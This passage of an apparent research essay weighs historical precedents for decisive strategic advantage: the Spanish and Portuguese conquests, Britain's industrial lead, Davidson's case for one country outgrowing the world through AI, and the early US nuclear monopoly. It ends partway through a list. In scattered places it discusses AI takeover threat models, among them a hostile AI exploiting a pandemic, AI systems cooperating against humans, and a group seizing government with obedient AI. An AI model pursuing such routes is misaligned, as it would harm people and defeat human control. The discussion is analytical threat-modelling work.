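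Restall also objects that the allies had their own aims. Publishers Weekly's review of his earlier book, *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, summarises his view that the conquest was in many respects a civil war between natives. Tlaxcala joined Cortés to balance against the Aztecs, much as Rhodes and Pergamum had brought in Rome against Macedon. Carballo explains that the allies did not expect to lose their independence, because a dominant city in central Mexico taxed its subjects but did not try to run their politics, religion or economy. The Tlaxcalans had no reason to think the Spaniards would rule differently.

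The conquest of Mexico is still a precedent for takeover even though the allies had their own aims, because they misjudged what they were dealing with. But the objection about their aims does show how much the final result depended on Spain. In August 1521 the Tlaxcalans and Tetzcocans could probably have destroyed the thousand Spaniards in Mexico if they had agreed to do it. Spanish rule became secure over the following decades, as settlers and royal officials arrived and epidemics killed most of the native population. Kokotajlo concedes that Cortés and Pizarro may have gained audiences and respect because they claimed to represent a powerful state. An AI acting without a state or a company behind it would have no comparable support.

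Kokotajlo replies to doubts about Spanish control in a discussion under *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, a follow-up post he wrote while reading more of the history. He argues that what matters most is when the conquered lose their last realistic chance to expel the invaders, even if consolidation is slow and the worst consequences come a century later. This test is sensible, but it means the conquests took longer. In Peru, the Inca still had that chance in 1536, three and a half years after Cajamarca, when Manco nearly retook his capital.

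### Technology, experience and disease

Kokotajlo called the Spanish advantage in technology modest, although the Aztecs and Incas had no iron weapons or horses. He has since explained that he meant how it would have looked on paper to someone who did not know the outcome, and he grants that, judged by results, it was large. On this reading, the cases show that people can badly underestimate a military advantage, but not that an advantage with small real effects is enough for conquest.

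For the follow-up post, Kokotajlo read William Prescott's 1840s histories of both conquests. He had predicted that steel armour would be the most important technology, but afterwards he ranked horses first, then armour, steel weapons and guns. He put the boats built for the siege of Tenochtitlan last, but added that they arguably belonged higher, since they may have been necessary to win the war. Many Spaniards had swapped their metal armour for Aztec cotton armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good.

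The political scientist J. C. Sharman plays down European technology more than Kokotajlo does. His article *Myths of military revolution* argues that Europe's overseas expeditions lacked the features historians associate with its military rise. According to Times Higher Education's review of his book *Empires of the Weak*, none of the European overseas empires formed between 1450 and 1750 relied on large professional armies of the kind that fought in Europe.

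Kokotajlo thinks the conquerors made up for the limits of their technology with better strategy and diplomacy, which they had learned from experience. Spaniards had been conquering Caribbean islands since the 1490s, and the Portuguese had been building forts along the African coast for even longer. Pizarro interviewed Cortés before setting out, while the Incas had never heard that the Aztecs had fallen. This difference in knowledge explains Cajamarca well, because Atahualpa would hardly have walked into the square if he had known what happened to Moctezuma.

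The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that this account leaves out the main cause, disease. He said the American civilisations fell primarily to smallpox and other infections to which they had no immunity, and that the lesson for AI is that a hostile system might use a pandemic. In response, Kokotajlo added the caveat "In times of chaos & disruption, at least" to his conclusion. After reading three long histories, he withdrew the caveat and said his original claims were correct.

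He replied, in part, that the Incas outnumbered Pizarro's men by about 60,000 to one, so even if disease had killed 90 per cent of them, which is more than he thinks had died by that time, the ratio would still have been 6,000 to one. Barnett answered that a society which loses most of its people loses more than a proportional share of its strength, because its chain of command collapses and the survivors are often sick or caring for others. Barnett's argument is stronger, since these empires never owed their strength to raw population. An army of 80,000 needs officers, food and an undisputed ruler, and an epidemic can remove all of these.

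Kokotajlo has a stronger reply for Mexico, because Cortés had won over Tlaxcala and taken Moctezuma hostage before smallpox arrived. Kokotajlo puts Cortés's chance of winning without the disease at well over 10 per cent and possibly over 50. But he bases this partly on the claim that Cortés had already ruled all of Mexico for several months, which Restall and other historians doubt. The Spaniards then fled Tenochtitlan, and by July 1520 Cortés had lost everything he had gained without the help of smallpox except the Tlaxcalan alliance. In Kokotajlo's favour, smallpox killed Cortés's allies as well as his enemies.

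Kokotajlo also looked for evidence that disease later helped the Spaniards keep control, and found almost none in Prescott. This is weak evidence that disease didn't help, because Prescott wrote long before historians worked out how far the native population fell.

In Peru the epidemic killed the emperor and started the succession war before Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo replies that civil wars are common, so an invader can often find one. That is true, but it amounts to a milder version of the caveat he withdrew. Pizarro conquered a country whose ruling family had just split in two, and Cortés conquered one whose subjects and neighbours already wanted to fight the capital. "Division" would be a better word than "chaos", since the Aztec Empire was near the height of its power in 1519.

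His remaining reply to Barnett is that Albuquerque succeeded without help from disease. But Albuquerque took ports, and Sharman argues that this was roughly the limit of what Europeans could do in Asia. According to AEHE's summary of *Empires of the Weak*, Sharman attributes European expansion before the late eighteenth century to Europeans' deference to strong Asian and African states, disease in the Americas, and control of the sea, which local powers, who cared mostly about land, left to them. Any military advantage the Portuguese had in western India was not enough for large-scale conquest on land, according to Resenha Crítica's review of *The First World Empire*.

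Kokotajlo answers that Albuquerque wanted ports, and that Malacca alone had far more people and soldiers than he did. This is a fair reply, and Malacca does show that counting soldiers can be a poor way to predict a winner. But the three cases support Kokotajlo's argument less well than he needs, because none shows a small force bringing down a large empire without help from disease. Cortés and Pizarro had that help, and Albuquerque, who did not, never brought down a large empire. The East India Company's takeover of Bengal after 1757 comes closer to being such a case.

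### Knowledge and infighting

Cortés and Pizarro had some knowledge of the regions they invaded, so the premise that the conquerors knew little needs qualifying. Two Spanish expeditions had explored the Mexican coast before Cortés. He also had two interpreters, a shipwrecked Spaniard who spoke Maya and a Nahua woman, Malintzin, who spoke Maya and the language of the Aztecs. Pizarro had already made two voyages down the Pacific coast and had taken local boys to train as interpreters. Once they had formed alliances, both commanders could also draw on their allies' knowledge.

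Kokotajlo was surprised to learn how closely Aztec agents followed Cortés from the time he arrived. But the Aztecs lacked experience of Spanish tactics, such as fighting at night and using cavalry to kill commanders. They learned fairly quickly, but only by losing battles. So although the Spaniards knew little about Mexico, they knew more about what they were facing than the Aztecs did. Unlike Atahualpa, the leaders of a modern government facing an AI would know about Cajamarca and have heard years of discussion about AI takeover, but they could still misjudge what a new system can do.

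The conquerors fought each other. Cortés fought Narváez, and Pizarro fought a civil war with his former partner, Diego de Almagro, whose supporters killed Pizarro in 1541. Kokotajlo asks why no local ruler played the invaders off against each other. Manco tried something like it when he sheltered several of Almagro's men after their defeat, but they murdered him in about 1544.

The infighting also did less harm than it might have, because the factions wanted the same thing. Narváez's men had come to arrest Cortés, but they were willing to share in a rich conquest, and no Aztec noble could offer them more. They more than doubled his force. Kokotajlo expects that AI systems could likewise cooperate against humans while competing fiercely with each other. The history supports this only if the systems would gain more from conquest than from siding with humans against a rival system.

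### Failed expeditions

Three successes are weak evidence if many similar attempts failed, but Kokotajlo denies that he cherry-picked his cases. He argues that pure luck is unlikely because all three conquerors came from the same small part of Europe within a few decades, and that the Americas had no other empires as large as the Aztec and Inca for Spaniards to fail against. He also says that the first two cases led him to expect others like them, and that he found Albuquerque by searching, having not heard of him until the day he began writing.

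That was a real prediction, and it came true. But because he was searching for a successful conqueror, he could not learn from the search how often men like these failed. The table lists some of the better-known Spanish and Portuguese attempts of the same generation.

| Date | Commander | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1510 | Coutinho and Albuquerque | Calicut | Failed; Coutinho died |
| 1510 | Albuquerque | Goa | Succeeded at the second attempt |
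| 1511 | Albuquerque | Malacca | Succeeded |
| 1513 | Albuquerque | Aden | Failed |
| 1519–21 | Cortés | Aztec Empire | Succeeded |
| 1521 | Ponce de León | Florida | Failed; he died of a wound |
| 1521 | Portuguese traders | Tunmen, China | Failed |
| 1527–35 | Montejo | Maya of Yucatán | Failed twice |
| 1528 | Narváez | Florida | Failed; four known survivors of the march inland |
| 1532–33 | Pizarro | Inca Empire | Succeeded |
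| 1537–38 | Quesada | Muisca, Colombia | Succeeded |
| 1539–43 | Soto | South-eastern North America | Failed; about half the men died |

Five of the twelve succeeded. This is consistent with Kokotajlo's guess, in the discussion of his essay, that there had been one or two comparable failures for each success, which would mean a success rate of a third to a half. However, the list is not a random sample, and obscure failures are easier to overlook than obscure conquests. Even so, the conquest of the Muisca is good evidence for his argument. Only about 170 of Quesada's men survived the journey into the highlands, and they still overthrew the Muisca rulers.

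The failed expeditions also help to show what made the difference. Narváez led about 300 men inland in Florida in 1528, eight years after Cortés had beaten him in Mexico. Hernando de Soto had been with Pizarro at Cajamarca, and he too regularly seized local chiefs. Both men had Spanish weapons and first-hand experience, but neither found an empire whose ruler he could capture or whose enemies he could lead. The Maya of Yucatán, who lived in many small states, also held out far longer than the Aztecs. This fits Manning's point about Persia that a conqueror gains most from a state somebody else has already organised. Soto should have done better if Kokotajlo's explanation, based on technology and cunning, were nearly complete.

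Large armies did not guarantee success either. The Asian Review of Books' review of *Empires of the Weak* cites North Africa, where Portugal and the Habsburgs committed huge numbers of men and huge sums of money for little lasting gain. In 1578 a Moroccan army destroyed a Portuguese force of well over 10,000 men and killed the king who led it.

The conquests of Mexico and Peru show that a few hundred outsiders can bring down the government of several million people within about two years, if they find a divided country and enough allies. It is much harder to estimate how often this happens, partly because the successful commanders learned from one another, so the cases are not independent. Commanders also tended to avoid opponents they expected to lose to, so their success rate is probably higher than it would have been against targets chosen at random. None of the successes was against a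 united great power that knew what it was facing, and none came close to covering the world.

Ming China comes closest in the table to a test against such a power. The Portuguese had built a fort at Tunmen, near present-day Hong Kong, and refused officials' orders to leave. In 1521 a much larger Chinese fleet blockaded them and drove them away, and the next year the Chinese defeated more Portuguese ships that came. In 1557 the Portuguese gained a permanent base at Macao through bribery and negotiation, and they later paid the Chinese government rent for it.

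## Outgrowing rivals economically

Ming China made the Portuguese pay rent for Macao. Less than three centuries later, in the Opium Wars, Britain forced China to hand over Hong Kong. Much of the difference came from Britain's industrialization. A state can gain power relative to its rivals without conquering anyone if its economy grows faster than theirs for long enough. Some writers on AI think the country that leads in AI could do this on a much larger scale than Britain did.

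### Britain's industrial lead

Britain's share of world output rose from about 1 per cent in 1500 to about 9 per cent in 1870, according to Maddison's *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD* (2003). The figures before 1820 involve a good deal of conjecture.

| Share of world output (per cent) | 1500 | 1700 | 1820 | 1870 | 1913 | 1950 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1.1 | 2.9 | 5.2 | 9.0 | 8.2 | 6.5 | 3.2 |
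| United States | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 8.8 | 18.9 | 27.3 | 21.4 |
| Germany | 3.3 | 3.7 | 3.9 | 6.5 | 8.7 | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| Japan | 3.1 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 7.1 |
| China | 24.9 | 22.3 | 32.9 | 17.1 | 8.8 | 4.5 | 12.3 |
| India | 24.4 | 24.4 | 16.0 | 12.1 | 7.5 | 4.2 | 5.4 |

On these figures Britain never had the world's largest economy. China's was almost twice as large in 1870 and still slightly larger in 1913. The United States passed Britain in the early 1870s, before Britain had passed China.

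Britain did lead in manufacturing. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated how much of the world's manufactured goods each country made, and Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide* gives these figures:

| Share of world manufacturing (per cent) | 1750 | 1800 | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1.9 | 4.3 | 19.9 | 22.9 | 18.5 |
| United States | 0.1 | 0.8 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 23.6 |
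| Germany | 2.9 | 3.5 | 4.9 | 8.5 | 13.2 |
| China | 32.8 | 33.3 | 19.7 | 12.5 | 6.2 |
| India and Pakistan | 24.5 | 19.7 | 8.6 | 2.8 | 1.7 |

Asia lost ground both because others grew and because its own manufacturing per person fell. Bairoch also compiled an index of manufacturing per person, which Macmillan reproduces, with Britain in 1900 set at 100. Between 1750 and 1913, Britain rose from 10 to 115, while China fell from 8 to 3 and India from 7 to 2.

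Even so, Britain grew slowly by later standards. Broadberry, in *British Economic Growth and Development*, puts growth in output per person at 0.48 per cent a year between 1700 and 1870. At that rate, output per person takes about 145 years to double. Broadberry thinks Britain pulled ahead mainly because its economy rarely shrank.

Industry extended Britain's military reach. Steam gunboats could travel up rivers against the current and threaten inland cities. A richer country could also afford more warships, and from 1889 Britain aimed to keep its navy as large as the next two largest combined. But industry only partly explains Britain's reach. Indian taxes paid for a large army that Britain used across Asia and Africa, and India's economy was bigger than Britain's in 1870. The empire also covered its largest area half a century after Britain's share of world output peaked.

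How long Britain's lead in manufacturing lasted depends on the measure. Britain narrowly passed China to become the largest manufacturer around 1860, and the United States passed Britain around 1890. In manufacturing per person, Britain led from the late eighteenth century until the United States passed it some time between 1900 and 1913. Germany passed Britain in total output around 1907 but still manufactured less per person in 1913.

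Britain's lead in total output was so much shorter partly because its population was fairly small. In 1913 Britain had 46 million people and the United States had 98 million. Once a larger country had learned most of Britain's methods, it could produce more in total while still producing less per person.

### How other countries caught up

Britain tried to stop other countries from copying its methods. It banned skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricted exports of textile machinery until 1843. Neither policy worked very well. Samuel Slater, who had served an apprenticeship in an English cotton mill, sailed to America in 1789 and built spinning machines there from memory. By 1830 the United States and Belgium manufactured almost as much per person as Britain had in 1800.

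The American lag then stayed at roughly 35 to 40 years for most of the century. In 1900 Americans manufactured about as much per person as the British had in the mid-1860s. By 1913 they manufactured more per person than the British did.

Japan caught up militarily long before it caught up economically. After 1868 its Meiji government hired foreign engineers, sent students abroad, and built railways, shipyards and an army on European models. Japan defeated China in 1895 and Russia in 1905, yet on Maddison's figures its income per person rose only from 23 to 28 per cent of Britain's between 1870 and 1913. Its economy caught up much faster between 1950 and 1973, when it grew by 9.3 per cent a year and income per person rose from 20 to 69 per cent of the American level.

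China's fast growth followed the market reforms that began in 1978. Its economy grew by 6.7 per cent a year between 1973 and 2001, while the American economy, which was 4.8 times as large in 1973, grew by 2.9 per cent. At those rates, China would have caught up in about 2016. The International Monetary Fund dates this to 2014, though it uses different price data.

Most poor countries industrialised much later than the United States or Germany. The economist Bénétrix finds that manufacturing per person tended to grow faster in less industrialised countries only between 1920 and 1990, and that this tendency was strongest from 1950 to 1973. The methods of the Industrial Revolution therefore spread within decades to a few countries that were ready to use them, but took more than a century to reach many others.

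The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that how widely a country adopts a technology matters more than who invents it. He focuses on general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which have uses in almost every industry. They raise a country's productivity only after thousands of firms have reorganised their work around them, which takes decades and a large supply of ordinary engineers. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the new chemical industry, but the United States was better at spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts across many industries. In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, but it never overtook the United States, which made wider use of computers. If Ding is right, the country with the best AI could still fall behind one that uses AI in more of its economy.

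Ding's theory explains why Britain's inventions did not keep it ahead, but it rests on very few cases, and those cases have other explanations. Broadberry argues that the United States and Germany overtook Britain largely because their workers left agriculture, as Britain's workers had done earlier. American manufacturing was already more productive than British manufacturing by the mid-nineteenth century, several decades before the United States led in overall productivity. AI might also spread faster than electricity did, since sufficiently capable AI systems could do much of the engineering needed to adopt them.

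### Davidson's argument for outgrowing the world

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), the AI researcher Tom Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth alone. His argument depends on the difference between two kinds of growth.

When two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, their relative size never changes. If one starts twice as large as the other and both grow at 3 per cent a year, it will still be twice as large in a century. Superexponential growth means that the percentage rate itself rises. Davidson illustrates it with the hyperbolic formula

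Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is the economy's starting size and k is a constant. An economy of size Y then grows at the rate kY, so doubling its size also doubles its growth rate. The table follows two economies that start at sizes 2 and 1, with k = 0.01 and t in years.

| Year | Leader's size | Follower's size | Ratio | Leader's growth rate (per cent) | Follower's growth rate (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
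| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 25 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 | 4 | 1.3 |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 | 10 | 1.7 |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 | 100 | 2.0 |

The follower reaches size 2 in year 50 and would stay 50 years behind the leader at every later size. The ratio of the leader's size to the follower's rises because the leader grows by a larger factor in each successive 50-year period.

The formula also makes the leader infinitely large in year 50, so growth has to slow before then. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that practical limits usually bend such curves into an S shape long before they reach infinity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that AI progress would speed up for a time and then settle into very fast exponential growth, because each generation of AI takes some minimum time to build and test.

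Once growth is exponential again, the ratio of the leader's economy to the follower's stops rising. If the leader is L years ahead and both economies now double every D years, the leader's is 2^(L/D) times as large. In Davidson's example, an economy that is 50 per cent larger than its rival is 14 years ahead at today's growth rate of about 3 per cent. That lead would be seven doublings if the doubling time fell to two years, making the leader's economy 128 times as large, but only 2.6 times as large if the doubling time fell to ten years.

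Davidson expects growth to become superexponential once there is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any mental work a person can, and robots that can do the physical work. At present, a country that doubles its output doesn't double its workforce. With AGI, it could spend the extra output on more AI systems and robots, which would work to produce more output and so pay for still more of them.

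The historical record gives some support to the idea that growth speeds up as an economy gets larger. By Maddison's estimates, the world economy grew by 0.15 per cent a year between 1000 and 1500, 0.3 per cent between 1500 and 1820, 2.1 per cent between 1870 and 1913, and 4.9 per cent between 1950 and 1973. After 1973, however, growth slowed to about 3 per cent a year, even though the world economy was larger than ever.

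There is almost no historical evidence that larger countries grow faster than smaller ones. In 1820 China produced about a third of the world's output, but its economy shrank over the next fifty years. Britain's economy was about a sixth as large and grew by 2 per cent a year, while the American economy was smaller still and grew by more than 4 per cent a year. Growth sped up for the world as a whole while countries traded with and copied one another, but the biggest country did not benefit most.

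### Trade and the need for half of world output

The first difficulty Davidson considers is trade. Countries that trade freely tend to grow together, so the size of the whole trading bloc matters more than the size of any one member. The United States produces about 25 per cent of world output. If it stopped trading as superexponential growth began everywhere, the rest of the world would have the larger economy and would outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to be sure of outgrowing everyone else. It could then pull ahead even without trade, and it could use the threat of ending trade to obtain deals that kept it on course to dominate.

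Davidson thinks a bloc of the United States and its allies already meets this condition. He counts the United States at 25 per cent, the European Union at 15, Japan at 4, Britain at 3, Canada at 2 and Australia at 1.5, for a total of 50.5 per cent. Losing any one member would end the majority, although South Korea and Taiwan, which he leaves out, would add a little.

He also thinks the United States might pass half of world output by itself. He says Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. The ratio of American output to the rest of the world's is now 1:3, and an eightfold increase would make it 8:3, or about 73 per cent of the total. China's ratio would go from 1:4 to 8:4, or two-thirds of the total.

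The eightfold figure is correct for 1500 to 1870, but most of that period came before the Industrial Revolution. The table applies Britain's gain over three different periods to the United States and China today.

| Period | Increase in the ratio of Britain's output to the rest of the world's | Implied American share (per cent) | Implied Chinese share (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1500–1870 | 8.6 times | 74 | 68 |
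| 1700–1870 | 3.3 times | 53 | 45 |
| 1820–1870 | 1.8 times | 38 | 31 |

If the count starts in 1700, which is still generous, the United States only just passes one half and China does not. If it starts in 1820, neither comes close. Population growth also accounts for about half of the eightfold rise, since Britain's share of the world's population went from 0.9 to 2.5 per cent. AI workers would play the part in Davidson's argument that extra people played in Britain, so the contribution of population growth doesn't count against him.

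AI might change shares of world output by much more than steam did. If so, the argument that one actor could pass half has to rest on what AI can do, and the British example adds little to it.

### Dependence on foreign suppliers

No country makes everything it needs. The Dutch company ASML, for example, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced computer chips. A country that suddenly stopped trading would have to rediscover much of what its foreign suppliers know.

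Davidson thinks a determined country might accept this cost. If the United States had more than half of world output and a sudden break cut every country's output to a third of its previous level, the United States would still have more than half. If its economy then doubled every year, it would regain its old size in about 19 months. It could also separate gradually, so that its economy grew more slowly but never shrank.

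The weak point is the assumption that everyone loses equally. If the United States started with 60 per cent of world output and its output fell to a third of its previous level, while the rest of the world's fell only to two-thirds, the American share would drop to 43 per cent. That could easily happen if the rest of the world kept ASML and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC.

### Diffusion

Davidson finds diffusion the strongest objection and says he is most uncertain about it. Followers can copy technologies that the leader had to invent, which is how Japan and China grew so fast. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying American training techniques and improving on them. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons for longer to get better answers, it published a graph of how performance rose with computing time. Davidson thinks the graph alone made similar models much easier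 to build. Customers can also train their own AI on the output of any model they can use, and foreign buyers can take robots apart to learn how they work.

AI companies would also have strong reasons to sell abroad. Advanced AI is worth most when it has factories, raw materials and people to work with, and most of these are outside the United States. An American AI system might show German workers how to build better robots in existing German factories. If several AI companies competed for the business, the German firms might keep most of the profit. Whoever kept the profit, the new robots would be in Germany, where they could build the next generation and the government could tax them.

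To prevent this, the American government would have to stop its own companies from making profitable sales. Davidson doubts that it would normally do so, partly because many Americans would object to making the world poorer to dominate friendly democracies. He thinks it more likely that a small group would seize control of the government and use obedient AI to enforce the restrictions, or that the United States and its allies would extend existing controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries.

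Technology may spread to rivals less readily than the historical cases suggest if those rivals lack good AI of their own. Suppose the leader's technology advances a hundred times faster than normal, while engineers elsewhere still need six months to work out how a new product functions. By the time they understood it, the design would be the equivalent of fifty years out of date. Britain lost secrets when people like Slater left, but a company whose researchers are AI systems in its own data centres would have far fewer people who could leave with its secrets.

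However, if followers have AI that is almost as good, they can copy faster too, and a working example gives them a head start that the inventor did not have. So the leader probably has to deny its rivals capable AI, because keeping individual inventions secret would not be enough. Letting foreign companies rent its best models would give away much of the advantage.

### The danger of setting a precedent

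A bloc that outgrew the rest of the world might later split, with one part outgrowing the other in the same way. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of output. Fifty-one of them could trade only with one another and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. Anyone who foresaw this might refuse to join the first group of 51.

Davidson suggests that people might go ahead anyway because they accept the risk, as people who stage coups do, or because they could use AI to make binding promises not to split again. He gives most weight to the possibilities that a shared ideology would hold the bloc together or that the bloc would be a single country whose government could prevent a split.

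The point about government is convincing, but it applies only to a country that alone produces more than half of world output. A bloc would need something other than a shared government to hold it together, and ideology has often failed to do that. China and the Soviet Union were both communist when they fell out around 1960, and they fought on their border in 1969. Still, states do join coalitions that later turn out badly for them. In 284 BC, four states that Qin later conquered helped it fight Qi.

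Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world if it made a concerted effort to block diffusion. He does not know whether any country would make that effort.

### Claiming resources in space

Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that could collect the rest might increase its output enormously, if it had enough raw materials to use it. Davidson treats this as a separate route to dominance, because a country could claim resources that nobody yet controls without taking anything from its rivals.

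Whether this would make a leader more dominant depends on how countries divided the resources. A country with 60 per cent of world output might be able to claim only about 60 per cent of the resources, especially if others saw what was at stake. It would get far more if arriving first brought a large advantage. But even a proportional division could make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose a country briefly had 90 per cent of world output because its technology was ahead. Others would normally catch up once it ran out of things to invent. If it had already claimed 90 per cent of the solar system, though, matching its technology would no longer make them equal.

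The record-breaking empires that grew by adding unclaimed land are a partial precedent for outgrowing rivals by claiming resources in space. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids countries to claim territory there, but it has no means of enforcement against a country that is already far ahead of the others. The greater doubt is about timing, since rivals on Earth could respond long before anyone had built an industry across the solar system.

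### A single company

Davidson also considers whether one company could outgrow everyone else. It would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI, perhaps by automating its own research before its competitors and then buying most of the world's AI chips. It would then control nearly all the world's mental work, but it would still need factories, machines and robots.

He values the world's productive capital at about $400 trillion, four times annual world output. The company cannot buy that much, so it has to build machines that make more machines. Suppose it acquires $1 trillion of capital and has nine months before another company matches its AI. If its capital doubles every month, it ends with $1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion, more than the rest of the world's present stock.

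The result depends heavily on the doubling time. The company ends with about $23 trillion if its capital doubles every two months, and $8 trillion if it doubles every three months. Davidson estimates that doubling would take about a year just after AGI, which gives $1.7 trillion. He later added that the calculation should start after AI had improved itself much further, which makes faster doubling more plausible.

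The company would also need its government to let it acquire the industrial base of a superpower. Davidson considers the whole scenario plausible but unlikely.

### Whether growth would explode

Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much. Their main reason is that production has weak links, steps that limit output however well the others go. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes the growth economist Charles Jones, who points out that an ordinary desktop computer is about 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s. Over the same period, the American economy kept growing at about 2 per cent a year.

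*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models an economy where output depends on many tasks and no amount of one can fully replace another. A simplified version has ten tasks, with output equal to 1 divided by the sum of 1/Yᵢ, where Yᵢ is the amount of task i. If people produce 10 units of each, output is 1. If machines can do five of the tasks without limit, output only doubles, and if they can do nine, it rises tenfold. Moving the displaced workers to the remaining tasks would raise these gains to fourfold and a hundredfold, but output stays finite until machines can do the last task too.

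Jones and Tonetti fit their model to American data and simulate two scenarios. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. These dates are uncertain, partly because Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate which tasks firms had automated.

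Most published forecasts of AI's economic effect are too small to give one country half of world output. *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a White House report by the Council of Economic Advisers, examines whether AI might separate rich and poor countries as the Industrial Revolution did. Most of the estimates it collects are that AI will raise output by between 1 and 45 per cent, usually over ten years. If the United States gained the full 45 per cent and nobody else gained anything, its share of world output would rise from 25 to about 33 per cent.

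Nearly all of these estimates assume that AI can replace only some human work. The council includes one exception, a 2001 model by the economist Robin Hanson in which machines can do everything people do and the economy grows by 45 per cent a year. If the United States grew at that rate and the rest of the world grew by 3 per cent a year, the United States would reach half of world output in a little over three years. The forecasts differ mainly because of their assumptions about what AI will be able to do. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) likewise traces much of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes weak links.

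People who agree that weak links limit growth still disagree about how quickly AI will remove them. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post by Bayesian Investor responding to Jones, forecasts growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in Jones's fastest scenario. The blogger expects automation to come sooner than Jones does.

AI research may accelerate before the rest of the economy does. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) considers what would happen if AI did all the work of improving AI. The result depends on r, which compares how much better AI increases research labour with how much harder further improvements become to find. If r is above 1, progress speeds up. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r for three areas of AI research are between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range and nothing else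 slowed progress, it would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. AI has not yet raised research productivity enough to start this process, though newer systems are probably getting close.

These estimates are the best quantitative support for Davidson's premise that growth could speed up sharply, but they cover only AI research. Better AI does not immediately produce more steel, electricity or robots, so the leader could be far ahead in software while its share of world output barely changed. It might also become dangerous before becoming much richer. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that weak links slow AI's benefits but may speed up its harms, because an attacker can do great damage by breaking a single link, for instance by hacking the financial system.

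Rivals may also respond with force, a possibility Davidson deliberately leaves out. In Powell's model, a large, fast shift in power can make an attack worthwhile, and a country that seemed likely to have most of the world's output within a few years would be causing such a shift. Wealth alone also wouldn't give that country control over a nuclear power. The American economy is already about a thousand times the size of North Korea's, but the United States cannot dictate to North Korea.

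## The American nuclear monopoly and other short military leads

From 1945 to 1949 the United States produced roughly a quarter of the world's output and was the only country with nuclear weapons. In those years the Soviet Union brought communist governments to power across Eastern Europe, blockaded West Berlin and built its own atomic bomb. The American monopoly is probably the best test we have of whether a state can dominate its rivals by being the only one with a new and far more powerful weapon.

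### Bombs and bombers

For most of the monopoly, the United States had very few bombs. The table compares Gartner's estimates in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* with official figures. The energy secretary did not release numbers for 1946 to 1961 until 1993, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (2013).

| Year | Gartner | Official figures |
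|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 6 | 2 |
| 1946 | 11 | 9 |
| 1947 | 32 | 13 |
| 1948 | 110 | 50 |
| 1949 | 235 | 170 |
| 1950 | 369 | 299 |

The official figures are lower, probably in part because the early ones count bombs in the middle of the year.

Both columns overstate what the United States could have used at short notice. In April 1947 none of its bombs was fully assembled, and assembling one took about forty men two days. Only specially modified B-29 bombers could carry them. The Air Force had about 30 of these at the start of 1948, all at one base in New Mexico, though it had more than 250 nuclear-capable bombers by mid-1950. In September 1945 the Air Force's predecessor had asked for at least 123 bombs, and ideally 466. By the official count, the country did not have 123 until between mid-1948 and mid-1949.

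A few dozen atomic bombs were less decisive than they sound. In March 1945, about 300 B-29s with ordinary incendiary bombs killed around 100,000 people in Tokyo in one night, roughly as many as died at Hiroshima. An atomic bomb let one aircraft cause as much destruction as several hundred, but Japan had already endured months of such raids without surrendering.

### The Harmon report

In October 1948 the secretary of defense asked the military chiefs what their planned atomic attack on the Soviet Union would achieve. A committee under the Air Force general Hubert Harmon answered in May 1949. *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949) assessed the opening phase of a war plan called TROJAN, in which bombers would attack 70 cities in about 30 days. The plan called for 133 bombs, most of the stockpile at the time.

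The committee estimated that the attack would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, though not permanently. It could kill as many as 2.7 million people and injure another 4 million. Oil refineries would suffer especially badly, and aviation fuel would soon run short. But the attack would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or seriously weaken its leaders' control. Most of the population would rally against the United States. The bombing would also do little to stop the Soviet army from advancing quickly into parts of western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East, although the army's ability to keep fighting would decline as supplies ran out.

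These estimates assume that every bomb reached its target, which was generous. In January 1949 the new head of Strategic Air Command, Curtis LeMay, ordered a mock attack on Dayton, Ohio, and not one crew completed the mission as planned. The Soviet Union had also won the Second World War despite losing about 27 million people, ten times the committee's highest estimate.

Harmon and colleagues called the bomb the only means of quickly doing serious damage to Soviet war-making capacity, and expected its early use to save many Allied lives. Their committee included officers from three services that were competing for money, so the wording may be a compromise. Still, their estimate describes a weapon that would have helped the United States in a long war, whereas advocates of using the monopoly hoped to avoid one.

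### The argument for using the monopoly

The philosopher Bertrand Russell, best known as a pacifist, was one of the most prominent of these advocates. His argument had five premises:

1. The Soviet Union would soon have atomic bombs.
2. Two hostile nuclear powers would eventually fight a war that ruined civilisation.
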